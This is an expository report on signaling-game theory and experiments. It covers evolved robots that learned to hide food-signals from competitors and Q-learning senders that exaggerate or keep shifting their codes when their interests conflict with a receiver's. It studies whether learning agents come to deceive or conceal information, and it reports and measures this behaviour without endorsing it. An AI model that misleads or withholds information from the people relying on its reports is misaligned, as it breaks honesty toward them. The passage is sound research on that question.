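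where π(sᵢ, y) is what the strategy earns on average against the current receivers and π̄ is the average over all senders. The receivers follow a matching equation. A strategy that earns 0.6 when the average is 0.5 grows by 10% of its share per unit of time. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* gives three readings of the equation: as differential reproduction, as imitation of successful strategies, and as a limiting case of reinforcement learning, a link that later work extends to Q-learning.

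*Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) surveys what happens when the equation is applied to signaling. Even when senders and receivers have common interests, the outcome depends on how likely each state is. In Lewis's game with two equally likely states, almost every starting population ends up with a perfect code. If one state is more likely than the other, some populations end with receivers that always choose the act for the likelier state. When state 1 comes up 90% of the time, a receiver that ignores signals is right 90% of the time, so it gains little from a code that few senders use consistently, and senders gain nothing from using a code consistently if receivers ignore it.

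With three or more states, some populations settle on codes in which two states share one signal and another state has two of its own. The urn learners described earlier can get stuck in the same way. Adding a small rate of random mutation to the equation sometimes helps. In the game with two unequal states, almost all populations reach a perfect code if receivers mutate at least as often as senders. A learned code can therefore be coarse even without a conflict of interest, so experiments that find coarse signals or an unused channel need a control run with shared rewards.

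Conflict can also have less effect than the equilibria suggest. The published survey and an earlier draft by Huttegger and colleagues discuss a game in which the sender always prefers the act "high" and the receiver wants the act to match the state. Each cell gives the sender's reward and then the receiver's.

| | Act high | Act low |
|---|---|---|
| State high (probability 0.4) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| State low (probability 0.6) | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

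In every Nash equilibrium, the signals are unrelated to the state and the receiver chooses "low". The sender then averages 0.48 and the receiver 0.6. With a truthful code, the sender would average 0.88 and the receiver 1, but the sender could raise its own average to 1 by always sending the signal for "high", which would reduce the receiver's average to 0.4.

Huttegger and colleagues simulated this game in a small population whose members play both roles. At each step, one member dies and a newcomer copies someone else's strategy, favoring successful ones, or very occasionally tries a random strategy. With strong selection, the population spent 57% of its time signaling perfectly and 19% in Nash equilibria. Moving from babbling to the truthful code raises the sender's average payoff by 0.40 and also helps the receiver, while moving from the truthful code to lying raises the sender's by only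 0.12. Small populations therefore enter the truthful state more readily than they leave it. The effect fades as the population grows, and under the replicator dynamics, which assume an infinite population, this game produces no communication.

This result depends on chance events in a small group, and it is unclear how far it applies to a single pair of learning agents. It does show that a truthful code can be common even where it is not an equilibrium, so an experimenter who sees agents communicate honestly for a while despite conflicting rewards cannot conclude that the honesty is stable.

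### Chases that never end

In a zero-sum game, the receiver cannot benefit from the sender's signals at equilibrium. If the receiver did better by listening than by guessing, the sender would do worse by the same amount, and it could avoid that loss by babbling, which means sending signals unrelated to what it knows. However, learning agents do not necessarily reach an equilibrium.

In the two-state zero-sum game from the start of this report, evolving populations can fail to reach equilibrium. The receiver earns 1 for the right act, and the sender loses 1. Suppose senders use either a truthful code or the same code with its letters swapped, and receivers either follow the truthful code or invert it. When most senders are truthful, receivers that follow the code earn more and spread. Senders that swap the letters then do better, so the swapped code spreads. Receivers that invert the code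 now do better, and once they are common, truthful senders do better again. Under the replicator dynamics, the two populations repeat this cycle forever without converging to the babbling equilibrium at its center.

While the senders and receivers cycle through strategies, the signals carry information. When 70% of senders are truthful, signal A indicates state 1 with probability 0.7, or 0.12 bits of information. The information falls to zero only when the senders are evenly split. Yet over a full cycle the receivers are right exactly half of the time, no better than guessing, because by the time most of them have learned the code, the senders are changing it.

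The philosopher Elliott Wagner studied a richer game of this type in 2012. As in rock–paper–scissors, each state has one act that wins for the receiver, one that wins for the sender and one that is a draw. Signals are free and the two players' interests are completely opposed. Under the replicator dynamics, the populations follow a chaotic path rather than a regular loop, so two populations that start with almost the same mix of strategies eventually behave quite differently. Wagner found that the signals still carried information about the state, in amounts that varied over time. Huttegger and colleagues call such behavior a "Red Queen" chase, and they think it may also occur when interests only partly conflict and signals are costly. When signals carry a lot of information, the other side can exploit it, which reduces information transfer until a new rise can begin.

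Decades earlier, the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued that when interests conflict, senders evolve to manipulate receivers and receivers evolve to resist. Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* summarizes their 1984 version, in which this arms race makes signals ever more costly, while common interest leads to cheap signals that they called "conspiratorial whispers". In Wagner's game signals cost nothing, so the players can only keep changing what the signals mean. The arms-race argument suggests that signals may also grow louder or more elaborate as receivers discount them.

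Fully opposed interests require more than opposite rankings of acts. *Communication and Common Interest* reports that informative equilibria exist in some games where the sender and receiver rank the acts in exactly opposite orders in every state. These rankings don't show how much each player prefers one act to another, or how payoffs compare across states. The paper doesn't claim that informative equilibria exist in games where the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so it doesn't contradict the argument about zero-sum games.

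### What signal costs can do

The signals discussed so far cost nothing to send. Economists and biologists have long used the cost of signaling to explain why parties with conflicting interests signal honestly. In the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market, employers cannot see how able a candidate is, but if a signal costs more for weak candidates, only strong ones will send it. In the biologist John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, a parent decides whether to feed a child that may or may not be in need. The child always wants food, but the parent wants to feed it only if it is in need.

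If begging carries a large enough penalty, only needy chicks beg. *Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) argues that a moderate penalty can make begging partly honest. In a simplified game with invented numbers, one chick in three is needy. Food is worth 1 to a needy chick and 0.5 to a healthy one, and the parent earns 1 for feeding a needy chick or refusing a healthy one. The penalty would have to be at least 0.5 to deter all healthy chicks. Suppose it is only 0.2, all needy chicks beg, half of the healthy ones beg, and the parent feeds 40% of the beggars and no other chicks. A healthy beggar then gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from food on average, which equals the penalty, so healthy chicks do equally well whether or not they beg. Half of the beggars are needy, so the parent does equally well by feeding or refusing them. Needy chicks gain 0.2 on average by begging,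 and nobody can improve by changing only its own behavior. If more healthy chicks began to beg, parents that refused beggars would do better, feeding would become rarer, and healthy chicks would lose by begging.

In this outcome, begging raises the probability of need from 1/3 to 1/2 and carries 0.25 bits of information. Half of the begging is false and misleads the parent, but the liars gain nothing overall because begging itself lowers their payoff by as much as the deception raises it. The parent is right in 2/3 of cases, the same as if it refused everyone, so with these numbers the information helps only the needy chicks. Game theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium because it combines reliable and unreliable signaling.

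Fully honest signaling would be better for both sides in this example, but in general the cost needed for honesty can be so high that both would be better off if the signal had never evolved, as Bergstrom pointed out in 1997 (recounted in Quanta Magazine, 2013). It is also unclear how a population would reach an honest equilibrium. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* tests this with 1,000 random versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game, all of which have an equilibrium with costly, honest signals. It simulates each version from 1,000 random starting populations for 10,000 generations of the replicator dynamics. In almost half of the games, only a tiny proportion of the starting populations reached the honest equilibrium.

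Spence's game gives similar results. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found that full honesty is unlikely to emerge in this game and that partly honest mixtures matter more. Huttegger and colleagues report that a sizable proportion of starting populations spiral toward the hybrid equilibrium, and that low mutation rates make it more stable. Partial honesty also fits field observations better, since the costs that biologists measure in animal signals are generally too low to support full honesty.

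Who bears the penalty for begging matters as well as its size. In the example above, begging takes 0.2 from needy and healthy chicks alike, although only the healthy ones need deterring. If it took more than 0.5 from a healthy chick and nothing from a needy one, all begging would be honest and no chick would waste anything. Számadó, Zachar and Penn build a general theory on this idea, summarized in *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*, an article from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN. They argue that honesty depends on what a faker would have to give up, and that honest signals need not be wasteful. Economists reach a similar point starting from the Crawford–Sobel model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a penalty that is lowest for the truth and rises faster and faster as the report moves away from it. When the penalty is zero, the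 model is cheap talk again.

In all of these models, the theorist lists the possible strategies beforehand. *Maynard Smith revisited*, a study of the Sir Philip Sidney game with reinforcement-learning agents, points out that replicator dynamics cannot produce a strategy missing from the list, and that adding mutation only lets players switch between listed ones. Its agents learned a strategy that earlier analyses had often left out, in which the parent feeds the child only if the child does not beg. Neural networks choose from a far larger set of strategies, so they may find outcomes that no model included.

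### Four predictions

These models yield four predictions for trained agents, each of which depends on particular assumptions.

1. **Information transfer falls as the conflict of interest grows, and it vanishes past a threshold.** In the uniform version of the Crawford–Sobel game the threshold is b = 1/4. The figure assumes free signals, a single encounter, quadratic losses, and players that know b and respond optimally to each other. It also assumes that they find the most informative equilibrium, and learners may settle on a coarser one. A different set of states or payoffs moves the threshold. Repetition can remove it, since *Cheap talk when interests conflict* shows that cheap signals can evolve between opposed parties that meet again and again.

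2. **Receivers that can adapt discount misleading signals, so the sender's gain from deception shrinks.** This assumes that the receiver finds out how its acts turned out and adjusts at least as fast as the sender changes its code. A frozen receiver does neither. Huttegger and colleagues cite a proof by the economist Alan Beggs that nobody can permanently hold a simple reinforcement learner's average reward below the level it can guarantee itself, which for a receiver is what it earns by guessing. Shrinking is not the same as disappearing. If lies are rare enough that acting on the signal still pays, as in Skyrms and Barrett's simulated false alarms, a well-adjusted receiver keeps acting on it and the sender keeps part of its gain.

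3. **Play may cycle without settling, and signals can then carry information even under full conflict.** The models behind this assume large populations that respond gradually to what the other side is doing at the moment. Learners that average over past opponents may spiral inward instead, and learners whose step size falls during training may simply stop somewhere on the loop. Testing the prediction takes repeated measurements during training.

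4. **Suitable signal costs stabilize partial honesty.** The cost has to be above zero and can be less than what a liar gains when the receiver believes it. Senders with something true to report must also value the receiver's response more than liars do, or pay less for the signal. The receiver has to be able to respond to a signal some of the time, which a learner restricted to a single fixed response per signal cannot do. The prediction allows for a steady rate of false signals, so an experimenter who finds some deception in a game with costs has not refuted it.

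## Robots evolved to compete for food

Engineers at the Swiss institute EPFL and biologists at the University of Lausanne studied how signals evolve under conflict. They gave simulated robots small neural networks with random settings, let the robots look for food in groups, and bred the next generation from the most successful. Behavior changed through selection, as in the replicator dynamics, but the robots could use any strategy their networks could produce, as trained agents can, not just those on a preset list.

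Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten robots in a square arena three meters wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the colored paper beneath them. In each one-minute trial, a robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second at the poison.

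Each robot also had a ring that could glow blue and a camera that saw red and blue light in all directions. The robot's network had 30 adjustable weights connecting the sensors directly to three outputs, two for driving and one for the blue light. Blue light had no fixed meaning, and producing it carried no penalty. But only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its own place.

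The experimenters varied whether the ten robots in a group were clones or unrelated, and whether the parents of the next generation were the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of groups. For each combination, they evolved 100 groups over 500 generations and repeated the process 20 times from new random networks. They also evolved control groups whose blue lights did not work. Mitri's doctoral thesis on these experiments, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), reports how much working lights changed average performance.

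| Robots in a group | Parents chosen from | Effect of working lights | Where robots lit up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best groups | +14.1% | Mostly near food, or mostly near poison |
| Clones | Best individuals | +16.7% | Mostly near food, or mostly near poison |
| Unrelated | Best groups | +7.1% | Mostly near food, or mostly near poison |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | −4.7% | Mostly away from food |

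A clone that gives up its place at the food loses little in evolutionary terms, because the robot that takes the place carries the same genes. Selecting whole groups has a similar effect, since a robot then leaves offspring only if its group does well. Honest codes evolved with clones, with group selection, and with the two combined.

With clones and group selection, robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up mainly near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight runs they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Populations that signaled food averaged 259.6 points, against 197.0 for those that signaled poison, probably because a feeding robot can keep signaling for as long as it stays. No population switched codes in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signals or only the responses would have ruined the code, so each population kept the one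 it had, as players do in Lewis's game. Four populations switched from signaling poison to signaling food under the other two cooperative conditions, where robots lit up for only about a fifth of their time at the poison, compared with 82.3% for clones under group selection.

In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller evolved 20 more cooperative populations, which again arrived at two different signaling strategies. When the populations competed with each other, those with the more complex and less efficient strategy won.

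By contrast, unrelated robots selected as individuals tended to light up away from the food in all 20 runs, but in 17 of those runs they were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues called this a deceptive strategy that had evolved to reduce competition at the food. This left open why robots kept approaching a light that seemed to lead them to the wrong place.

### How random lights gave the food away

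Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied this last condition further in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They first took the lights out of the robots' control, so that each light came on at random half of the time. As the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, their lights became concentrated around it. After generation 2, blue light was significantly stronger near the food than elsewhere, and after generation 9 the robots were significantly attracted to blue light. The feeding robots' lights revealed the food to competitors, which exploited this information even though no signal had evolved.

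Mitri and colleagues measured this information by dividing each searching robot's view into four quarters and ranking them by the amount of blue light. They then counted the share p of time steps in which the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest, and so on:

$$I = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}} \qquad\qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \log p_q$$

The index I is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any of the four quarters and 1 if it always lies in a quarter of the same brightness rank. For example, I is 0.12 if the food lies in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16%, and it is also 0.12 if the darkest quarter is the one with 52%. Like mutual information, the index measures how much a robot could learn from the light, but not whether the light points toward the food.

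The experimenters then let the networks control the lights. In the first three generations, the robots lit up about half of the time wherever they were. As they became better at finding food, the information rose to a peak of 0.12 at generation 16. Robots that lit up at the food now attracted competitors, so those that stayed dark there left more offspring. Information fell sharply until generation 46, and after generation 52 robots were consistently less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

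### Why the concealment stayed incomplete

The information in the robots' blue light never fell to zero, even after 500 generations. Mitri and colleagues explain this by the robots responding less to the light. Lighting up at the food harms a robot only if others respond. As more robots stopped lighting up there, blue light became a less reliable sign of food, and the robots' attraction to it declined between generations 36 and 200. A robot that still lit up at the food then attracted fewer competitors, so selection against doing so weakened. Mutations kept producing such robots, and the system reached a balance after 50 to 100 generations.

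The measurements weakly support this explanation. Selection against lighting up near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

Weak selection also allowed the robots to differ widely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

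Blue light could still indicate food because the robots crowded around the food. If eight robots are feeding and each lights up 13% of the time, the average in the last ten generations, the area near the food contains about one light at any moment. If the other two robots keep their lights on constantly, the rest of the arena contains two. The area near the food covers 2.4% of the arena, so light is about 20 times as dense there.

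To test the role of mutation, Mitri and colleagues cut the rates of mutation and genetic recombination to a hundredth of their usual values from generation 250 on. Robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but neither the information their light gave about the food's location nor their attraction to blue light changed significantly. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots had become better at finding food, so more of them gathered there and made up for the missing light. Mutation therefore explains some of the remaining light at the food, but the information also depends on where the robots are, which they cannot hide without giving up the food.

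### Concealment or deception

A robot that lights up far from the food and attracts another robot misleads it. By Fallis and Lewis's standard, the light is deceptive only if the robot lights up there because misleading others benefits it. The robots' lights were on half of the time before any selection took place, so we would expect some lights away from the food even without a benefit. If luring competitors away had greatly benefited robots, they should have come to light up more often away from the food than they did at the start. Mitri and colleagues instead report that robots lit up less, with the greatest decrease near the food. They also measured selection on lighting up near the food, which does not show whether lighting up elsewhere benefited the sender.

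Mitri's thesis reinterprets the 2007 result, concluding that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information by suppressing their signals. Press coverage such as National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* nevertheless described the 2009 finding as deception. Both studies show signal suppression, but neither proves active deception, which remains possible.

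The loss of performance is also inconclusive. Mitri's thesis attributes it to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light, which scored 0.01 on average, compared with 0.29 for robots with the best response. The other 97.7% did not differ significantly from the best. By these figures, however, the extreme robots would lower average performance by only about 2%, roughly half of the 4.7% loss. The rest could come from lights that misled robots, or from small losses across the population.

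There is better evidence that the robots turned off their lights because others could see them. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller evolved some groups that could emit blue light but not see it. Their lights still accidentally revealed something about the food. Unrelated robots that could see blue light evolved significantly less reliable signals than those that could not.

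### Comparison with the predictions

The same follow-up study tests the models' first prediction, that information transfer falls as the conflict of interest grows and vanishes past a threshold. It used groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness, from unrelated robots to clones, and selected the best individuals in 30 runs at each level. Less related robots had a greater conflict over the food. Signal reliability, measured in much the same way as I but only when a robot could see blue light, rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58), and so did performance (0.64). Relatedness had no significant effect on the performance of blind robots, which suggests that the gains came from better signals.

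Bacteria show a similar pattern. In a selection experiment, *Conflict of interest and signal interference* found that lower relatedness caused the chemical signaling they use to coordinate to partly break down.

The first half of the prediction therefore holds, but the second does not, since some information survived even among unrelated robots. The Crawford–Sobel model assumes that a sender can babble freely, but a robot's light always comes from where the robot is, so lighting up at random still reveals the food. Robots would have to stay dark at the food to reveal nothing, and selection for this behavior weakened before all of them evolved it.

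Unrelated robots did not become honest when the experimenters deducted 0.04 points for every time step a robot's light was on. Relatedness, reliability and performance were linked in much the same way as before. This fits models of costly signalling, in which honest senders must benefit from a response. An unrelated robot at the food does not benefit from one, whatever the penalty for using its light.

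The second prediction, that adapting receivers discount misleading signals, fits the robots fairly well. On a scale from −1 (always moving away from a lit robot) to 1 (always approaching it), attraction averaged 0.06 after generation 36 when the lights could evolve, and 0.2 when they were random. The robots discounted blue light but did not ignore it. Animal-signaling theory may explain why. According to *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of capuchin monkeys, receivers can keep responding to an unreliable signal if ignoring a true one does serious harm and following a false one does little. A robot that has not found the food may lose little by checking a light.

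The prediction covers only how discounting reduces the sender's gain from misleading. In the robots, discounting also reduced what a sender lost by being informative, which removed much of the pressure to hide.

### What selection leaves open about learning

Each robot's weights stayed fixed for its whole life, and its only memory was a trace of its last contact with food or poison, which faded within seconds. A robot that followed a misleading light therefore could not learn to avoid such lights. The population became less attracted to light only because robots that were misled left fewer offspring. This decline took more than 150 generations, whereas a learning receiver might discount a signal after being misled a few times. The experiments therefore can't show how long a learning sender could benefit from a false signal, or whether the sender or the receiver would adapt faster.

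Selection also works on a robot's total score over ten trials, while reinforcement learning can adjust the probability of a particular signal according to what followed it. A learner might therefore discover a rewarding deceptive signal that selection would miss. The robots' networks had no layers between sensors and outputs, so they could hardly have produced elaborate deception, and its absence is weak evidence about larger networks.

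In *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, Winfield (2024) adds that such experiments resemble a farmer's selective breeding more than natural selection, because the experimenter decides what counts as success, and that the test arenas are typically much simpler than natural environments. The experimenter's role is less of a problem when comparing these robots with trained agents, since the designers of those agents also choose the reward.

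Some of the findings may still carry over. A review, *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, reports that robots that learn from each other can give up some of their own chances of survival to help those they share information with, so shared learning can have an effect similar to shared genes. Weakening selection also has a counterpart in policy-gradient training. If the receiver stops responding to signals, all signals earn the sender the same reward, and the advantage that drives its learning shrinks toward zero. A neural agent that learns to withhold information might then stop improving while its signals still reveal something.

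## Simple reinforcement learners in the standard cheap-talk game

Unlike the robots, which kept one set of signaling habits for life, reinforcement learners can change theirs after every round. Two groups of economists have tested some of the simplest ones in the Crawford–Sobel game, for which theory gives exact benchmarks. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, found that a learning sender and a learning receiver settle into a Nash equilibrium. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, paired a learning sender with a receiver that always responds optimally, and found that the sender's code never stops changing if their interests conflict. Both groups used Q-learning with the softmax rule, so the different results must come from other parts of the setup.

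### From Q-learning to replicator dynamics

Let Q(x, m) be the sender's estimate for message m in state x, and μ(x, m) the softmax probability that it sends m in that state. If the sender updates its estimates in very small steps, chance variations average out, and each estimate drifts steadily toward the message's current average payoff u(x, m), faster when the gap is larger. Within any one state, Q equals τ ln μ plus a constant, so Calvano and colleagues can eliminate Q and describe learning by the probabilities alone:

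$$\dot\mu(x,m)=\mu(x,m)\Big[\,u(x,m)-\bar u(x)\;-\;\tau\big(\ln\mu(x,m)-\overline{\ln\mu}(x)\big)\Big]$$

A bar marks an average over all messages in state x, weighted by how often the sender uses them, and τ is the softmax temperature. Without the τ term, this is the replicator equation, applied separately in each state to one sender's message probabilities instead of to population shares.

The term in τ represents exploration and favors rare messages. Suppose a sender in some state uses one message 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. The term adds about 4.5τ to the rare message's growth rate. The rare message's share then holds steady only if its payoff is about 4.6τ lower than the common one's. At τ = 0.1 that gap is 0.46, larger than most payoff differences in this game, so the sender tries nearly every message. At τ = 0.0001 a gap of 0.0005 is enough to keep a message that rare.

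The equation reaches a fixed point where the payoff differences and the exploration term cancel out. The sender still sometimes uses inferior messages there, so this point is not exactly a Nash equilibrium, but it approaches one as τ falls toward zero. Calvano and colleagues prove that if the sender's policy converges and exploration is small enough, the policy ends up arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) summarizes work by Leonardos and Piliouras showing that exploration can also change which equilibria are stable.

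The equation describes an idealized learner that updates its estimates for all messages at once. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the message it has just sent, so its estimates for rare messages become outdated. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, show that this can have a large effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, ordinary Q-learners can cooperate for so long that this temporary phase looks like the final outcome. The replicator form fits variants that take larger steps for rarely used actions, or that average many rounds before each update. In earlier work, Barfuss found good agreement when learners averaged 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not when they averaged fewer.

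Calvano and colleagues study an ordinary Q-learner, whose estimate for each message changes at a rate proportional to how often the sender uses that message. As long as exploration keeps every message in use, the estimates have the same resting points as in the idealized replicator form. Calvano and colleagues therefore use the replicator form to find these points and the ordinary form to check whether they are stable. Their proofs also require that learning steps shrink over time and that exploration falls to a low level but never stops.

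Condorelli and Furlan study two agents that both learn and eventually stop exploring. They consider the end points of such learning mathematically intractable for now and rely on simulation.

### Two learners whose exploration fades

In their main simulations, Condorelli and Furlan use six equally likely states (0 to 1 in steps of 0.2), six messages and 11 acts (0 to 1 in steps of 0.1). The sender's table holds 36 estimates and the receiver's holds 66. Both agents move their estimates 10% of the way toward each new reward, and neither keeps a record of earlier rounds. The temperature starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 200,000 rounds.

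Condorelli and Furlan tested 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5, with 1,000 runs at each level. A run counted as converged once neither policy had changed by more than 0.1% for 10,000 rounds. All runs converged, typically within a million rounds. Because policies tend to freeze when exploration fades, they then checked whether either agent could gain by changing its behavior. At nearly all levels of bias, the agents had reached a Nash equilibrium with high precision. They fell short at a few levels near the points where truthful equilibrium disappears and where babbling becomes the only equilibrium, but even there the average loss from not responding optimally was at most about 0.00085.

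With only six states, the equilibria differ somewhat from those of the continuous game. Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium when the bias is small, because the smallest exaggeration raises the receiver's act by 0.2. A sender with a bias of 0.08 would rather have an act 0.08 too low than one 0.12 too high. Some communication is also possible slightly above the usual threshold of b = 1/4. Suppose the sender has one message for state 0 and another for the rest, so that the receiver chooses 0 or 0.6. In state 0 the sender wants an act of b, and it prefers 0 to 0.6 as long as b is below 0.3. The same reasoning gives the most informative equilibrium at every level of bias.

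| Bias b | States that share a message in the best equilibrium | Information (bits) | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None | 2.58 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 1.46 | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.037 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.067 |
| Above 0.30 | All | 0 | 0.117 |

The learned codes carried steadily less information as the bias b rose. For b between 0.1 and 0.3, play converged to either the best equilibrium or the second-best one, which is the code in the next row of the table. With a smaller bias, the learners did worse than the best equilibrium. They found the fully truthful code only when the bias was almost zero, and by about 0.05 they had switched to the three-message code that becomes the best one above 0.10.

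Condorelli and Furlan suggest that the learners drop to a less informative equilibrium when the sender is nearly indifferent between the two. Averaged over all states, however, the sender's advantage from the better equilibrium doesn't shrink as the bias grows. The sender's average loss is the receiver's plus b², so the three-message code's average loss is 0.02 lower than the next-best code's for both players at any bias between 0.10 and 0.15. The sender's incentive to follow the code does shrink in particular states. In state 0, the sender's own message leads to act 0 and the next one up leads to act 0.3. At b = 0.11, the sender's losses from these messages are 0.012 and 0.036. At b = 0.14, they are 0.020 and 0.026, a difference that would have little effect on a learner with a high temperature.

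This would also explain why exploring for longer helped. When the temperature fell more slowly, the learners reached an equilibrium more often, and it tended to be closer to the best one. Across 25 combinations of settings, intermediate learning rates worked best. The main findings also held with three or nine states, with different numbers of messages and acts, and with other ways of penalizing errors. When the sender had only three messages, the agents tended to find the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow.

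In one variant, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver did worse than under babbling and the sender did better, as if the sender had learned to manipulate the receiver. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect this happens because the receiver sometimes has several equally good acts. A receiver that responds optimally can always ignore the messages, so it can't do worse than under babbling in an exact equilibrium. The result therefore needs further study before anyone treats it as learned deception.

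In laboratory versions of the game, people commonly reveal more than they would in the most informative equilibrium. The simple learners come closer to that equilibrium.

### An optimal receiver and shared interests

Calvano and colleagues have in mind a platform such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to many hosts. The algorithm learns from how hosts respond, and each host tries to make the best use of the suggestions but is too small to influence the algorithm. In the model, the receiver knows the sender's current policy, including how often it explores, and always chooses the average state given the message. It can choose any number, not just one of 11. The long-run results are the same if the receiver instead learns for itself, but faster than the sender.

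When the sender and receiver have the same interests (b = 0), the sender always abandons babbling. Suppose there are 21 states between 0 and 1, and the sender uses all messages equally often in every state, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. By chance, the sender then starts using message A twice as often in state 0.9. The receiver's response to A rises to about 0.518. This reduces the sender's loss from sending A in state 0.9 from 0.16 to 0.146 and increases it in state 0.1 from 0.16 to 0.175. The sender therefore learns to use A more in high states and less in low ones, which raises the receiver's response further.

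Calvano and colleagues measure how far this process goes by the share of the possible gain that a code achieves, from 0 if the receiver gets no useful information to 1 if it always learns the exact state. They prove that learning can settle only on codes that meet three conditions. States that share a message must be next to each other, the middle state must have a message to itself, and neighboring groups may differ in size by at most one state. With 21 states, the worst code that meets these conditions has groups of 1, 2, 3 and 4 states on each side of the middle one and still achieves 98% of the possible gain.

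That figure depends on the measure. The worst code carries about 3 of a possible 4.4 bits of information, or 68%. It does so well on payoffs because the states it groups together are close to each other, so mistaking one for another lowers the receiver's payoff only slightly.

The simulations matched the proof. In 1,000 runs that started from babbling, the sender reached between 98.0% and 99.5% of the possible gain, and in another 1,000 that started from a truthful code, it reached between 98.5% and 99.7%. No run in either set ended with a fully truthful code.

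The reason is that a receiver discounts messages from a sender that explores. If the sender picks a random message half of the time, as it might early in training, the receiver answers the message for 0.9 with 0.7, halfway between the reported state and the overall average. The sender's reward is highest when the answer is 0.9, so it does better by sending the message for 1, which the receiver answers with 0.75. This exaggeration leads the states near each end to share messages. Exaggerated messages are therefore not evidence of a conflict of interest. When the temperature fell very slowly, the sender nearly always moved from these codes to the truthful one.

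### How conflict keeps the code moving

Calvano and colleagues prove that when the sender and receiver have conflicting interests, the sender's policy has no chance of settling on any equilibrium if exploration is small but never stops. With 21 states, this holds for any bias above 0.025. Since a policy that converges must end up near an equilibrium, the sender's policy has to keep changing.

Spare messages make the best equilibrium unstable. At b = 0.1 with 21 states, this equilibrium uses three messages, one for state 0, one for states 0.05 to 0.35 and one for states 0.4 to 1, and the receiver answers them with 0, 0.2 and 0.7. The sender sends the other 18 messages only occasionally, while exploring, and equally often in every state. They therefore carry no information about the state, and the receiver answers them with 0.5. In state 0.4 the sender wants 0.5, but its usual message brings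 0.7. Once it has tried a spare message often enough to learn that it brings 0.5, it switches, and the equilibrium breaks down.

In standard theory, the receiver can avoid this by treating an unexpected message as if it were one of the usual three. This doesn't work if the sender never stops exploring, because then no message is unexpected. The sender could also use all 21 messages, with several synonyms for each group of states, but these groups can split. If one synonym is used slightly more often in the higher states of its group, the receiver responds to it with a slightly higher act, which makes it even more attractive in those states, and the group splits.

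In simulations with b = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the sender kept one or more stable messages for the highest states, each covering several states. Below a cutoff, its code was close to truthful but never stopped changing. At b = 0.1, if each low state starts with its own message, one cycle might run as follows.

1. In state 0 the sender wants an act of 0.1, so it starts sending the message for 0.1, and its loss drops from 0.01 to almost nothing.
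2. The receiver now gets this message in two states and lowers its response to 0.05. In state 0.1, where the sender wants 0.2, its loss rises from 0.01 to 0.0225. It moves up to the message for 0.2.
3. The response to that message falls as well, and the sender in state 0.2 moves up in turn. Meanwhile, the message that state 0 borrowed now comes only from state 0. The receiver answers it with 0, and the gain from borrowing it has disappeared.
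4. The original message for state 0 now appears only through exploration, so the receiver answers it with 0.5. In state 0.4, this is exactly what the sender wants, and it takes over the message.
5. As the message becomes a reliable sign of state 0.4, the response falls to 0.4. In lower states the sender can now gain by borrowing it, and the process starts again.

Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an "escalator". The message that once stood for 0 now stands for 0.4, and that number will fall again as the sender uses the message in lower and lower states.

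Both players did better in the cycle than in the best equilibrium. With 21 states, the formula used for the six-state game gives a receiver's loss in the best equilibrium of 0.025 at b = 0.1 and 0.058 at b = 0.2, compared with 0.092 with no information. The receiver's loss in the simulations was well below these values. Equilibrium codes have to be vague so that the sender has no reason to exaggerate. In the cycle, the sender could almost always gain by changing its messages, but it learns too slowly to take every opportunity, and meanwhile the receiver gets nearly exact reports. Slow learning thus gives the sender some of the benefit of committing to honesty, which it otherwise cannot do in cheap talk.

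If slowness is what helps, a sender that searches more thoroughly should do worse. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the temperature more slowly, the sender's final payoff did eventually fall, whereas slower cooling had led to the best code when interests were shared. A designer who doesn't know whether the algorithm's interests match its users' therefore can't choose a cooling schedule that suits both cases.

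### Whether inflated messages deceive

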